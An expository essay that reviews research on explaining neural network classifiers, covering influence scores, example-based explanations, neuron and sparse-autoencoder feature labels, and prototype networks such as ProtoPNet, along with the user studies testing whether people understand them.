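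According to Poché and colleagues, later work by Basu and others found that influence estimates for deep networks are fragile. Bae and others replied that the scores are good estimates of something else, roughly what would happen if the photograph were removed while the network stayed close to its present predictions. If Bae and others are right, an engineer can still use the scores to find photographs that matter to the present network. But a visitor who reads "without this photograph, the label would have been different" may wrongly conclude that a network retrained from scratch without it would give a different label.

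### What can someone do with an influential photograph?

Influence scores can help engineers trace a model's mistakes to its training data. Koh and Liang trained a simple model on the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which of them would return to hospital. They had deliberately removed 20 children from the data, leaving only four, three of whom had returned. The model then made wrong predictions for many other children. When the researchers calculated how much each training record had influenced one of these mistakes, the four children's records had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential record. Inspecting the model's weights had not revealed the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

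The researchers could turn the scores into a rule because the four records shared an obvious property that had its own column in the data. A related calculation then confirmed that this column accounted for much of the influence. Photographs don't come with columns that record what they have in common. When Koh and Liang studied a network that distinguished dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it recognise one fish were pictures of dogs. The calculation may well have been right, but a user who asks why the network classified an image as a fish and sees a dog can't tell what would change the answer.

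A user may not be able to see what gives a photograph its influence. In another experiment with the same network, Koh and Liang altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to notice and retrained the last layer. They chose the image and the alteration separately for each new photograph, and made the network mislabel 335 of 591 photographs that it had previously labeled correctly.

Influence scores can also miss shortcuts. If thousands of training photographs show robins among leaves, removing any one of them would hardly change the classifier, so each gets a small score, even though together they are the reason it relies on leaves. The five most influential photographs might all be odd or mislabelled, and the warden wouldn't learn from them that the classifier relies on leaves. Even a user who knows which photographs shaped the classifier can't tell from that alone what it will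 do with a robin on snow. She has to work out a rule from the photographs and test it, just as she would with nearest neighbours.

### From an answer to its training text

The same calculation works for text. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses it to trace a text model's prediction back to training examples. A positive score means the model would probably have been less confident in its prediction without that example, and a negative score means it would have been more confident. A reader can see what a training sentence says, so it is easier to guess why it mattered than it is with a picture of a dog.

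A language model that writes whole answers learns from far more text, so tracing its output is much harder. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, searches for matching text instead of estimating influence. It highlights stretches of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data and shows the documents that contain them.

A match and an influence score support different conclusions. Suppose a language model writes that robins defend their territories in winter, and a search finds the same sentence in 40 training documents. The reader knows that the model's training included the sentence, and can judge whether the documents are reliable, but she doesn't know whether any of them affected the answer. The model might have written the same sentence after learning from hundreds of paraphrases, and removing one of the 40 documents would probably not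 change the answer. Conversely, a document that strongly influenced the answer might share no phrase with it.

For the same reason, a matching document may help her check the claim about robins without helping her understand the model. To see whether it does both, researchers could show people the matches for some answers and ask them to predict which other questions the model would get wrong. Poché and colleagues called in 2023 for user studies of influence methods, which they consider harder to interpret than similar examples.

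### What people conclude from the examples

User studies of nearest neighbours are easier to find but still uncommon. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson cite a survey of methods that explain neural networks by retrieving similar cases. Only a few of the papers in that survey included tests with users.

Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where a network tries to guess what users draw. When the network failed, some users saw "normative" examples, which were training drawings of the thing they had meant to draw. Others saw "comparative" examples, which were similar drawings of other things. Users who saw normative examples felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Comparative examples didn't always improve users' opinion of the system, and the researchers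 suggest that these examples sometimes exposed its limitations.

These results concern how well people felt they understood the network. If it fails to recognize someone's drawing of an avocado, normative examples can show her how other people draw avocados, which may help her next attempt. But if the network classified her drawing as a pear, she would probably learn more about why it failed from the similar drawings of pears. The examples that most increased people's sense of understanding may therefore have been the less informative ones, although only testing whether people could predict the network's output would settle that.

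Kenny, Ford and colleagues asked people to judge the answers of a network that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They varied whether people saw nearest neighbours and how often the network was wrong, from 3 to 60 per cent of the time. Across three studies, the neighbours affected only how people saw the mistakes, which they judged to be "less incorrect". The neighbours did not increase trust, which depended on the number of mistakes and fell once the network was wrong more than about 3 per cent of the time. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports the same effect of neighbours on judgements of mistakes in two experiments with 349 people. People also found the network less reasonable as its errors rose above 4 per cent.

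It isn't clear whether the more lenient judgements are a good sign. Suppose the network reads a hurried 4 as a 9, and the display shows three 9s with loops that don't quite close. A user who thinks "I can see how that happened" may have understood something about this mistake. She may also have become less sure that it is a mistake, which is dangerous if her job is to catch wrong answers. Researchers can't distinguish these reactions from her rating of correctness alone. They could test whether she had learned something about the network by checking whether she had become better at predicting which other 4s it would misread.

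People can at least check a network's answer when it classifies digits they learned at school. Ford and Keane (2022) compared users with different levels of familiarity with the written numbers that a network classified. In a later paper, they reported that people unfamiliar with the numbers struggled to use the neighbouring training examples and often missed subtle boundaries between the classes.

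To help such users, Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, changed how a program picks the examples. It first uses LIME and a related method to find up to seven regions of the image that matter to the network for each class. It then makes an average image of the class by taking the median of every pixel. Finally, it picks the three training images with the lowest values of

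$$\sum_{i} \left\lVert M^i \odot (N - P_c) \right\rVert^2$$

where $N$ is a training image of the predicted class, $P_c$ is the average image of that class, and $M^i$ is a mask that keeps region $i$ and blanks out the rest. The symbol $\odot$ means that the program multiplies the two images pixel by pixel.

The researchers tested this on 98 people with handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that participants were not expected to know. Each person judged the network's answers for 36 digits, half of them wrong, with either ordinary nearest neighbours or the new examples:

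| | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided examples |
|---|---|---|
| How correct wrong answers seemed (1 to 5) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| How correct right answers seemed (1 to 5) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Judgements that were right | 65% | 70% |
| Judgements that were wrong | 21% | 17% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The remaining judgements were presumably neutral. The new examples made people more critical of wrong answers without making them doubt right ones, so a general suspicion of the network can't explain the improvement. But people didn't find the new examples more helpful, and they reported no more trust or satisfaction. Both groups found examples less helpful when the network was wrong (about 3.2 out of 5) than when it was right (about 4.4), even though they needed explanations most when it was wrong.

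The study had no group without examples, so it can't show whether ordinary neighbours help. They may do harm. When the network misclassifies a digit, a search for neighbours within the predicted class finds the members of the wrong class that most resemble that digit, which makes the mistake look reasonable. This would fit what Kenny, Ford and colleagues found. If so, part of the improvement may come from removing a misleading display.

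The formula also suggests what people learned. It compares training images with the average of their class and doesn't include the digit that the user is judging. If the program searches the whole class, as Ford and Keane describe, every digit that the network labels "4" will come with the same three typical 4s. A user can look at them, see that the new digit is different and reject the answer. That is useful, but users could have caught the same mistakes with three good 4s from a Kannada schoolbook. The network affects which regions count in the search, but users see only whole digits and can't tell which regions those were.

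## Do the inputs that most activate a neuron show what it does?

An engineer repairing the classifier may want to know what a single neuron, or unit, does. A unit computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the layer before it. (In a convolutional network, a unit is usually a filter that slides over the whole image, and researchers average its values.) To label a unit, the engineer runs the classifier on thousands of photographs, sorts them by the unit's activation and looks at the top nine or ten. If they all show a red breast, she labels the unit "red breast".

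She can also have a program generate an image for the unit, much as it generates the images that Mann prefers for a whole class. This method is called feature visualisation. The program starts with random noise and changes the pixels in many small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\nabla a(x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps and $a(x_t)$ is the unit's activation. The gradient $\nabla a(x_t)$ shows how to change each pixel to raise the activation fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

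Generated images should have an advantage over photographs because they can separate features that usually occur together. In photographs, for example, dogs' eyes nearly always appear in dogs' faces, but a generated image might contain only eyes.

### Predicting a unit's response

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people learn more from generated images than from photographs. They used Inception V1 (GoogLeNet), a convolutional network. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, either all photographs or all generated. They then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more.

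The ten participants in the main experiment chose correctly 92 per cent of the time with photographs and 82 per cent with generated images. Without any images to learn from, they were close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they were right, they were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment with 23 people, participants again did better with photographs, and there was no significant difference between experts and laypeople. When participants had only one strongly activating image to learn from, accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and about 64 per cent for generated images.

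This is evidence, though not decisive, against Mann's view that generated images come closer than sets of real ones to being exemplars. She was writing about why a classifier gives a label, while these participants predicted the activations of units in the middle of a network. Participants could also succeed without knowing which feature mattered. If nine photographs and one of the new ones show robins, a participant can match the robins without knowing whether the unit responds to the breast, the beak or the leaves. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right photograph. They defend the test by saying that users want to know how units respond to natural inputs, which is a good reason to use it for measuring prediction.

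### Covering part of the photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) devised a test in which matching whole photographs is less useful. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit and covered part of each with a square. One square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that still activated the unit strongly, so knowing that the unit responded strongly to pictures of robins, for example, wasn't enough.

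Five groups of 50 online participants took the test, four with different kinds of reference image and one with none. The group shown generated images was right about 67 per cent of the time. The groups shown photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch scored 66 to 67 per cent. The group without reference images scored 60 per cent. Always picking the copy in which the main object was more visible would have scored 63 per cent. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

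*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, defines an explanation's utility as the share of correct predictions with the explanation minus the share without it. By this measure, photographs raised accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points in the matching test, but by only 6 or 7 when people had to predict the effect of covering part of an image. The second test is limited because a square of fixed size may not fit the feature that matters. Still, generated images did no better than photographs in that test, even though they were supposed to help most with what-if questions of this kind.

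Newer methods might do better. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that four people and two AI models rated the images from its method as clearer than those from two rival methods. But the raters judged whether four images shared a clear concept and didn't have to predict anything, so their ratings measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Are larger models easier to interpret?

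A network with too few units for all the features it learns may have to use one unit for several features, so larger networks might have clearer units. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using nine models with between 6.8 and 89 million parameters. Some had been trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 people took the matching test and gave over 130,000 responses.

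For every model, people were right about 80 per cent of the time with photographs, which again helped more than generated images. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the smallest and one of the oldest, and the most recent designs were slightly harder to interpret. The study can't rule out an improvement at much larger sizes, but it gives no reason to expect one.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports larger differences between models. It finds that Vision Transformers and smaller, less accurate convolutional networks usually have less interpretable units. However, its scores estimate how clear and similar a unit's example images look to people, so a model could have clearer examples without its units being easier to predict.

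### The middle of the range

In the matching test, the new photographs were usually extreme cases too. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two models with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Such a photograph still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of the others, but accuracy fell sharply with natural reference images and came close to guessing with generated ones.

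An invented unit shows how this can happen. Suppose its activation depends on how much orange-red a photograph contains, and the engineer has a collection of 10,000 photographs:

| Activation | Photographs | Robins | Berries, bricks or autumn leaves | Nothing orange-red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 9 | 90 | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| 3 to 6 | 900 | 180 | 720 | 0 |
| 0 to 3 | 9,000 | 265 | 1,235 | 7,500 |

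The top ten are all close-ups of robins, because nothing else in the collection fills the frame with so much orange-red. The engineer labels the unit "robin's breast". But of the 1,000 photographs with an activation above 3, only 235 show robins. If each photograph has the middle value for its row, the top ten account for only 2 per cent of the total activation in those 1,000. A hedge full of berries may activate the unit enough to push the model's label towards "robin", which the engineer wouldn't expect.

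She could have avoided this mistake by looking at ten photographs from each row. A generated image might also have helped with this unit, since it would probably be orange-red all over. With real units, though, generated images helped less than photographs in the harder test.

The real units' activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. Zimmermann and colleagues take this as a sign that a unit behaves much the same way in the middle of its range as at the top. That may be true of what the unit computes, as it is in the invented case. But the engineer sees only the photographs, and these can still change from robins to berries along a smooth curve.

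### One neuron, three meanings

The top inputs also depend on which collection of text researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that turns each sentence into 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones were about historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described characters taking things out of bags, pockets and coats.

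Anyone who used only one collection would have had a clear label for the neuron that seemed well supported. Bolukbasi and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Across four collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

They also asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found one in 80 per cent of the sets that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. But the figure was 82 per cent for sets that scored highest on a random combination of neurons. There were only 25 to 33 sets of each kind, but the result weakens the case for treating a clear pattern as evidence that a neuron has a special role.

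Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. First, each collection covers only a narrow part of the language, and the model represents the collections so differently that a simple classifier can tell them apart. Second, the model gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of any direction tend to be close together and have something in common. Similarly, the ten northernmost villages in Britain are all in Shetland, and people in the ten northernmost in Italy mostly speak German, but neither fact explains what "north" means. Third, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One found an average of 1.6 patterns per set, and another found 0.56.

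Some directions in the model seem to have a stable meaning. The researchers checked pairs of neurons and common words, and for 1.9 per cent of the pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four collections. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of pairs showed such a trend. Most of the patterns found in one collection may therefore not hold in another, and Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every label on several collections.

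### Features from sparse autoencoders

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. Researchers try to recover these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns a list of activations $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild the original list from it. As *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) explains, training minimises the average of

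$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding it. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in the long list, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Researchers call each position in the long list a feature and label it in the same way as a neuron. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), for example, describes an image feature whose top photographs share a white throat and black eyes.

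These features are often easier to label than neurons, but they aren't guaranteed to be the ones the network uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, this kind of training can't reliably separate them. An autoencoder trained only on pictures of robins among leaves might therefore produce a single feature for both red breasts and leaves.

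Top examples can also make a feature look narrower than it is. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a feature whose strongest examples concern nuclear weapons, while weaker ones mention troops and an attack. Another seems to be about space shuttles, but it also responds to other kinds of shuttle and to the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise.

A feature can also fail to respond to text that fits its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had language models write new texts with the same properties as a feature's top examples, then checked whether the feature responded to them. Many features that seemed easy to interpret often failed to respond. People who compared the texts confirmed that the new ones resembled the originals, so bad imitations don't explain the failures. On average, features responded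 less reliably in wider autoencoders, which have more features.

### Scoring the labels

A large autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to label. Researchers therefore give each feature's top examples to a language model, which writes a label, and use a second model to score it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two influential systems. In OpenAI's, the scoring model reads the label and predicts how strongly the feature responds to each word or piece of a word in some passages. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations. EleutherAI's Delphi cut the cost by a factor of about 150, partly by asking the simpler question of whether a passage contains anything that fits the label. In a variant called fuzzing, the model judges whether marked words in a passage fit the label.

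A scorer can do well on some of these tests without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), Xupeng Chen examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 features on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features and their labels. Most of the passages had been cut so that the strongest response fell on the middle word. A rule of answering "yes" whenever the middle word was marked was right 97.9 per cent of the time, with both kinds of passage counted equally. The language models that read the labels were right 83.8 per cent of the time.

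Neuronpedia doesn't store which words were marked, so Chen had to reconstruct them. But a rule that only counted the marks, which depends less on the reconstruction, still scored 96.9 per cent. The language models rarely seem to have used the shortcut, though very few cases could show whether they did. The shortcut may therefore not explain their scores, but 84 per cent looks less impressive when a rule that ignores the label can reach 98 per cent.

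Chen also tested labels on passages cut at random places, which removes the clue from position. For 49 features, predictions by a commercial model called Jev correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average. The correlation fell to 0.013 when he shuffled the labels among the features, so the labels do contain information. But a correlation of 0.331 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activation. Part of the shortfall may come from the model making the predictions, since a smaller open model reached only 0.194 on the same passages.

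Scores also depend on how researchers set up the test. According to Chen, one study found that the choice of text and examples affected scores more than the autoencoder's design did. He also cites work by Heap and others in which the usual measures gave good scores to autoencoders trained on random networks. Such a network hasn't learned anything, so a good score alone doesn't show that a label describes something the model learned.

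Another problem arises when a wider autoencoder splits one feature into several, because the pieces don't always correspond to meaningful parts of the original concept. *DECODE* (2026) notes that scoring features one at a time can miss this, since each piece may still look clear on its own.

### From the parts to the whole

Even an accurate label for every neuron wouldn't show the engineer how the neurons together classify a photograph as a robin. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza observes that neurons do simple arithmetic, and that looking at one in isolation doesn't show what it contributes to the network's behaviour.

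Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, make a broader criticism. They think most research on explainable AI follows a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop separate methods for particular users and situations. They accept that such methods can answer narrow questions, but they don't think the answers add up to an account of how the system works. In their view, this strategy doesn't provide functional understanding, by which they mean knowing how the parts of a trained system work together to produce its behaviour. The understanding they seek is close to objectual understanding. Páez uses "functional understanding" for almost the opposite, an understanding that leaves out these inner workings.

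Their main reason is safety. Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so people need another way to anticipate failures. CLIP, the model that matches images with text, would classify an apple as a phone if someone stuck on a paper label reading "phone". A map that highlighted the paper would show what CLIP relied on but not why. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of things and to written words, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

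Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study trained networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would divide a behaviour into simpler tasks, find the parts of the network that carry out each one, test their account by experiment and, where possible, rebuild the mechanism. Kästner and Crook's main example is the work of Chris Olah and colleagues on units in Inception V1 that respond to curves.

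Olah's team first used feature visualisations to sort the units in the first five layers into families. They then checked how the apparent curve detectors responded to natural images. These units might have been responding only to a few familiar curved objects, so the team also tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the units responded to those too. The researchers traced the connections back towards the input and found that simple edge filters feed into units for lines, which combine with units for rough curves to detect finished ones. Finally, one of them set the weights of a new network by hand to follow this scheme, and its responses closely matched those of the original.

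This procedure avoids many of the problems with top examples, because the team used pictures to form hypotheses and then tested them on inputs chosen to separate the possibilities. But the curve circuit has only about 50,000 of the network's 6.8 million parameters, less than 1 per cent, and detecting curves is only an early step towards naming an object. Kästner and Crook present the case as a proof of principle and admit that such research takes far more time and labour than applying a single method. If the reserve's engineer traced the circuit for red breasts in the same way, she would know how the classifier detects them. She would still have to trace what it does with leaves, and how it weighs the two, before she could tell the warden how the classifier will label a robin on snow.

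## Can people see how a prototype network decides?

A prototype network computes every label from a list of comparisons and can print that list, which would spare the engineer much of the work of tracing circuits. The best-known design is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues trained to recognise 200 species of birds. Someone who could read its list correctly would know what counted towards a label and by how much.

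### From patches to a score

ProtoPNet starts with an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of vectors. Each vector represents one patch of the photograph and contains 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version. Another layer holds 2,000 learned prototypes, ten for each species, which are vectors of the same length.

The program compares each prototype with all 49 patches. For each patch it calculates the squared distance $d^2$ between the two vectors. It then turns the distance into a similarity score:

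$$s = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The logarithm is natural, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the two vectors are identical. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.69, a squared distance of 0.1 gives about 2.40, and a perfect match gives about 9.21. The scores of 3.954 and 1.447 for the two sparrows' heads then correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The program keeps only the highest of the 49 scores, so a match counts equally wherever it lies in the photograph.

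Finally, for each species, the network multiplies each prototype's score by a weight and adds up the results. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. A later step pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues don't want the network to reach a label mainly by ruling out the alternatives.

Suppose the reserve had a ProtoPNet with only two prototypes for "robin", one from a red breast and one from green leaves, each with a weight of 1. Suppose also that the squared distance is 0.1 when a photograph contains the feature and 1 when it doesn't, and that the best rival class always scores 3.5:

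| Photograph | Breast | Leaves | Score for "robin" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin among leaves | 2.40 | 2.40 | 4.80 | robin |
| Robin on snow | 2.40 | 0.69 | 3.09 | something else |
| Empty hedge | 0.69 | 2.40 | 3.09 | something else |

A visitor who saw the scores for the first photograph would learn that half of the total came from leaves. She could then work out, as the warden can, that a robin on snow might get another label. But to do this she has to know what each prototype responds to, and the program gives her only a picture, without a description in words.

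### How a prototype gets its picture

During training, a prototype is a list of numbers that needn't correspond to any photograph. Training adjusts the prototypes and the convolutional network together. The aim is for the network to label photographs correctly, and for every training photograph to have a patch close to one of its own species' prototypes and no patch close to another species' prototypes.

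The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from the training photographs of the same species, so each prototype is now the vector of one real patch, such as the head of a particular sparrow. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement leaves a correct label unchanged if it moves the prototypes only a little and the label had a clear lead over the others.

To display the patch, the program computes the prototype's similarity to each of the 49 positions in the training photograph the patch came from. It stretches the resulting map to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the 5 per cent of pixels with the highest similarity. A similar map for the new photograph shows where that photograph best matches the prototype.

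A network loses little accuracy when prototypes are added. Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six convolutional networks and compared each version with the same network without prototypes. The differences in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.5 percentage points to a gain of 2.9.

### Does the network explain itself?

Chen and colleagues call ProtoPNet's reasoning transparent because the network classifies with the same scores it displays. They compare it to the reasoning of an ornithologist or doctor who points out typical features. The last step of the calculation supports their claim, because anyone with the scores and weights can redo the addition and get the same label, which LIME's equation doesn't guarantee.

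However, the addition starts from similarity scores produced by a convolutional network that nobody can follow. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore proposes a second method to explain ProtoPNet's learned prototypes. Without such help, a user has to make two assumptions, either of which can be wrong. One is that patches with a high score look alike to her for the same reason that they are close together inside the network. The other is that the box marks what produced the score.

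### Alike to the network, different to the eye

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues argue that ProtoPNet's display is interpretable only if the network and a person find the same patches similar. They looked for patches that the network finds similar but a person doesn't, and for the reverse.

In one experiment, researchers took photographs that ProtoPNet had labelled correctly and explained sensibly, for instance by matching the bird's head with a prototype of a head. They then changed the pixels slightly to lower the match score for the real head and raise it for another part of the picture. No colour value changed by more than 8 steps out of 255, too little for people to notice. Afterwards the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than the real head had received, and still labelled the bird correctly.

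The researchers measured how often this worked for two of their networks. For each of 200 photographs, they tried to move the five prototypes that matched it best. They could move at least one of the five to an arbitrary place in 99.5 per cent of the photographs for one network and 93 per cent for the other.

Visitors' photographs won't contain noise designed to mislead the network, so we can't learn much from this experiment about how often ordinary explanations go wrong. It shows only that a high score doesn't guarantee a likeness people can see. The other experiment is more worrying, because it used a fault that could easily arise in practice.

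Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of 100 of the 200 species with JPEG, a common file format that leaves faint marks in an image. They trained three ProtoPNets on the mixed collection. Such a mixture might arise in practice when photographs come from different sources. The networks were right 80 to 82 per cent of the time on test photographs with the same mixture, but only 45 to 50 per cent of the time on the same photographs without compression. Only about half of the photographs differed between the two tests, so accuracy on that half must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

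The networks had learned to use the compression as a shortcut, but the display didn't show this. It showed the head of a bird in a compressed image beside the prototype's head, with a high score. A visitor would naturally conclude that the shape or colour of the head had mattered, and since the two heads did look alike, she would have no reason to doubt it. But when the researchers removed the compression, the score for the same head dropped sharply. Like the volunteer with his table, the visitor had only seen two features together and couldn't tell which one the network used.

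Both problems have partial remedies. After training new networks on deliberately disturbed photographs, the researchers could move a prototype in only 34 and 27 per cent of cases, but accuracy fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent in one network and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent in the other. Compressing a random half of the training photographs, regardless of species, barely reduced accuracy and made the scores much steadier, though not completely stable. However, an engineer would have to suspect that compression was the problem before she could do this. Without rejecting prototype networks, Hoffmann and colleagues ask for caution, especially in fields such as medical imaging, where people are worse at spotting an absurd match than they are with birds.

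Someone could also exploit the gap on purpose. In *Birds look like cars* (2025), Baniecki and Biecek take an attacker's approach to analysing deep networks that their designers call intrinsically interpretable. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, mention an image classifier that used car reflectors to characterise a species of bird. Someone shown a car reflector as the match for a robin would know that something was wrong, but a matching beak would not warn them, even if the network had matched the beaks because of a mark people can't see.

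### A box around the wrong thing

The rectangle can mislead people even when the similarity score is sound. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, found prototypes whose strongest activation lay in several pieces of background around the subject. The smallest rectangle containing all the pieces also contained the subject, so the display seemed to point to it.

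Suppose a robin is in the middle of a photograph and a prototype responds to leaves at the top left and bottom right. The most strongly activated 5 per cent of pixels cover about as much area as two and a half of the 49 patches. If they lie at opposite corners of a block of 5 by 5 patches, the box drawn around them covers all 25, which is about half the photograph, but only a tenth of the box is strongly activated. The visitor sees a box around the robin and concludes that the network matched the bird.

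Davoodi and colleagues avoid this by drawing an irregular outline around the area where the activation is above 70 per cent. The outline describes the map accurately, but in a deep convolutional network each of the 49 vectors also draws on pixels well outside its own patch. An outline around the robin's breast therefore shows where the matching vector sits in the grid, but the leaves next to the breast may also have contributed to that vector. To find out, someone would have to alter the leaves and see whether the score changes.

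Chen and colleagues partly solve the problem of backgrounds by looking at the training patches closest to each prototype. If those patches come from several species, the prototype usually shows background and the program can remove it. This works for harmless backgrounds such as sky or water, which appear behind all kinds of birds. It wouldn't work for leaves that appear mostly behind robins, because nearly all the closest patches would come from photographs of robins. The network would keep using the leaves as a shortcut for recognizing robins. This could even be useful to the warden, because she would discover the problem if the display outlined the leaves clearly.

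### Later designs

Many later networks still compare images with prototypes but change other parts of the design. ProtoTree places the prototypes at the branches of a decision tree, so the network checks for one part after another and can also use a part's absence as evidence. Its version for birds has 511 prototypes instead of 2,000. ProtoPool lets several species share a prototype. It also favours prototypes that match one place in a picture much better than the rest, to discourage prototypes of background. In Deformable ProtoPNet, the pieces of a prototype can shift relative to one another. TesNet and SPARROW are both designed to keep prototypes from duplicating each other.

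PIP-Net (2023) deals more directly with the difference between what the network treats as similar and what people see as similar. In *ProDG*, Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026) credit it with closer alignment and more coherent, faithful patches. In *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) say it makes each prototype correspond to a connected piece of an image that people can interpret.

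Coherent patches should help people see what a prototype has in common with its matches. But the network may be responding to something else, because a coherent patch of feathers can also contain compression marks. Repeating the JPEG experiment on PIP-Net would be a good test of how much better the newer design aligns what people see in a prototype with what the network responds to.

### Believing wrong predictions

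In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use prototype explanations to tell right predictions from wrong ones. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each and compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two heatmap methods: GradCAM, which makes saliency maps for already trained networks, and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions of an image. The participants saw photographs of birds but no species names, so they had to rely on the explanations.

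In one task they saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought it was correct. In another they saw explanations for four possible predictions and picked the one they thought was correct, with 25 per cent expected from guessing:

| | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree | GradCAM | BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 73.2% | 66.0% | 72.4% | 75.6% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 53.6% | 62.8% | 67.2% | 57.6% |
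| Picked the right one of four (when the model was right) | 54.5% | 33.8% | 71.2% | 45.6% |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and think that explanations create trust even when the prediction is wrong. Their design can't quite show that, because it had no group without explanations. They reasoned that such a group would have had no relevant information, but its answers would have shown how often people believe a prediction without an explanation. If that figure were also near 60 per cent, the explanations would have added little trust.

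ProtoPNet's explanations did carry some information. People believed its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, compared with 5 points for GradCAM. But when they had to choose among four predictions, they did better with GradCAM. The four versions also weren't equally complete, because the researchers kept ProtoPNet manageable by hiding its similarity scores and weights and showing mainly the matched patches.

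The ProtoTree results suggest that people can know how to follow a decision tree without understanding the prototype matches it relies on. Participants answered 86.5 per cent of the questions about a simple practice tree correctly, so most of them knew how to follow one. But they did no better than chance when judging whether ProtoTree's predictions were correct. They apparently couldn't tell whether a part of the photograph matched a prototype, as the network defines a match, and understanding the tree didn't help them with that.

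Kim and colleagues also compared people's similarity ratings with the networks' scores. For ProtoTree the correlation was 0.06, or almost no agreement. For ProtoPNet they correlated the ratings with the rank of each match, so a negative correlation would mean agreement, and found −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other. Neither figure was statistically significant, so they conclude that there is a gap between people's judgments of similarity and the network's. However, the significance levels they report are what ten data points would give, presumably one for each rank. With so few points, even a correlation of −0.52 could fail to reach significance, so this is weak evidence against ProtoPNet, much weaker than the evidence against ProtoTree.

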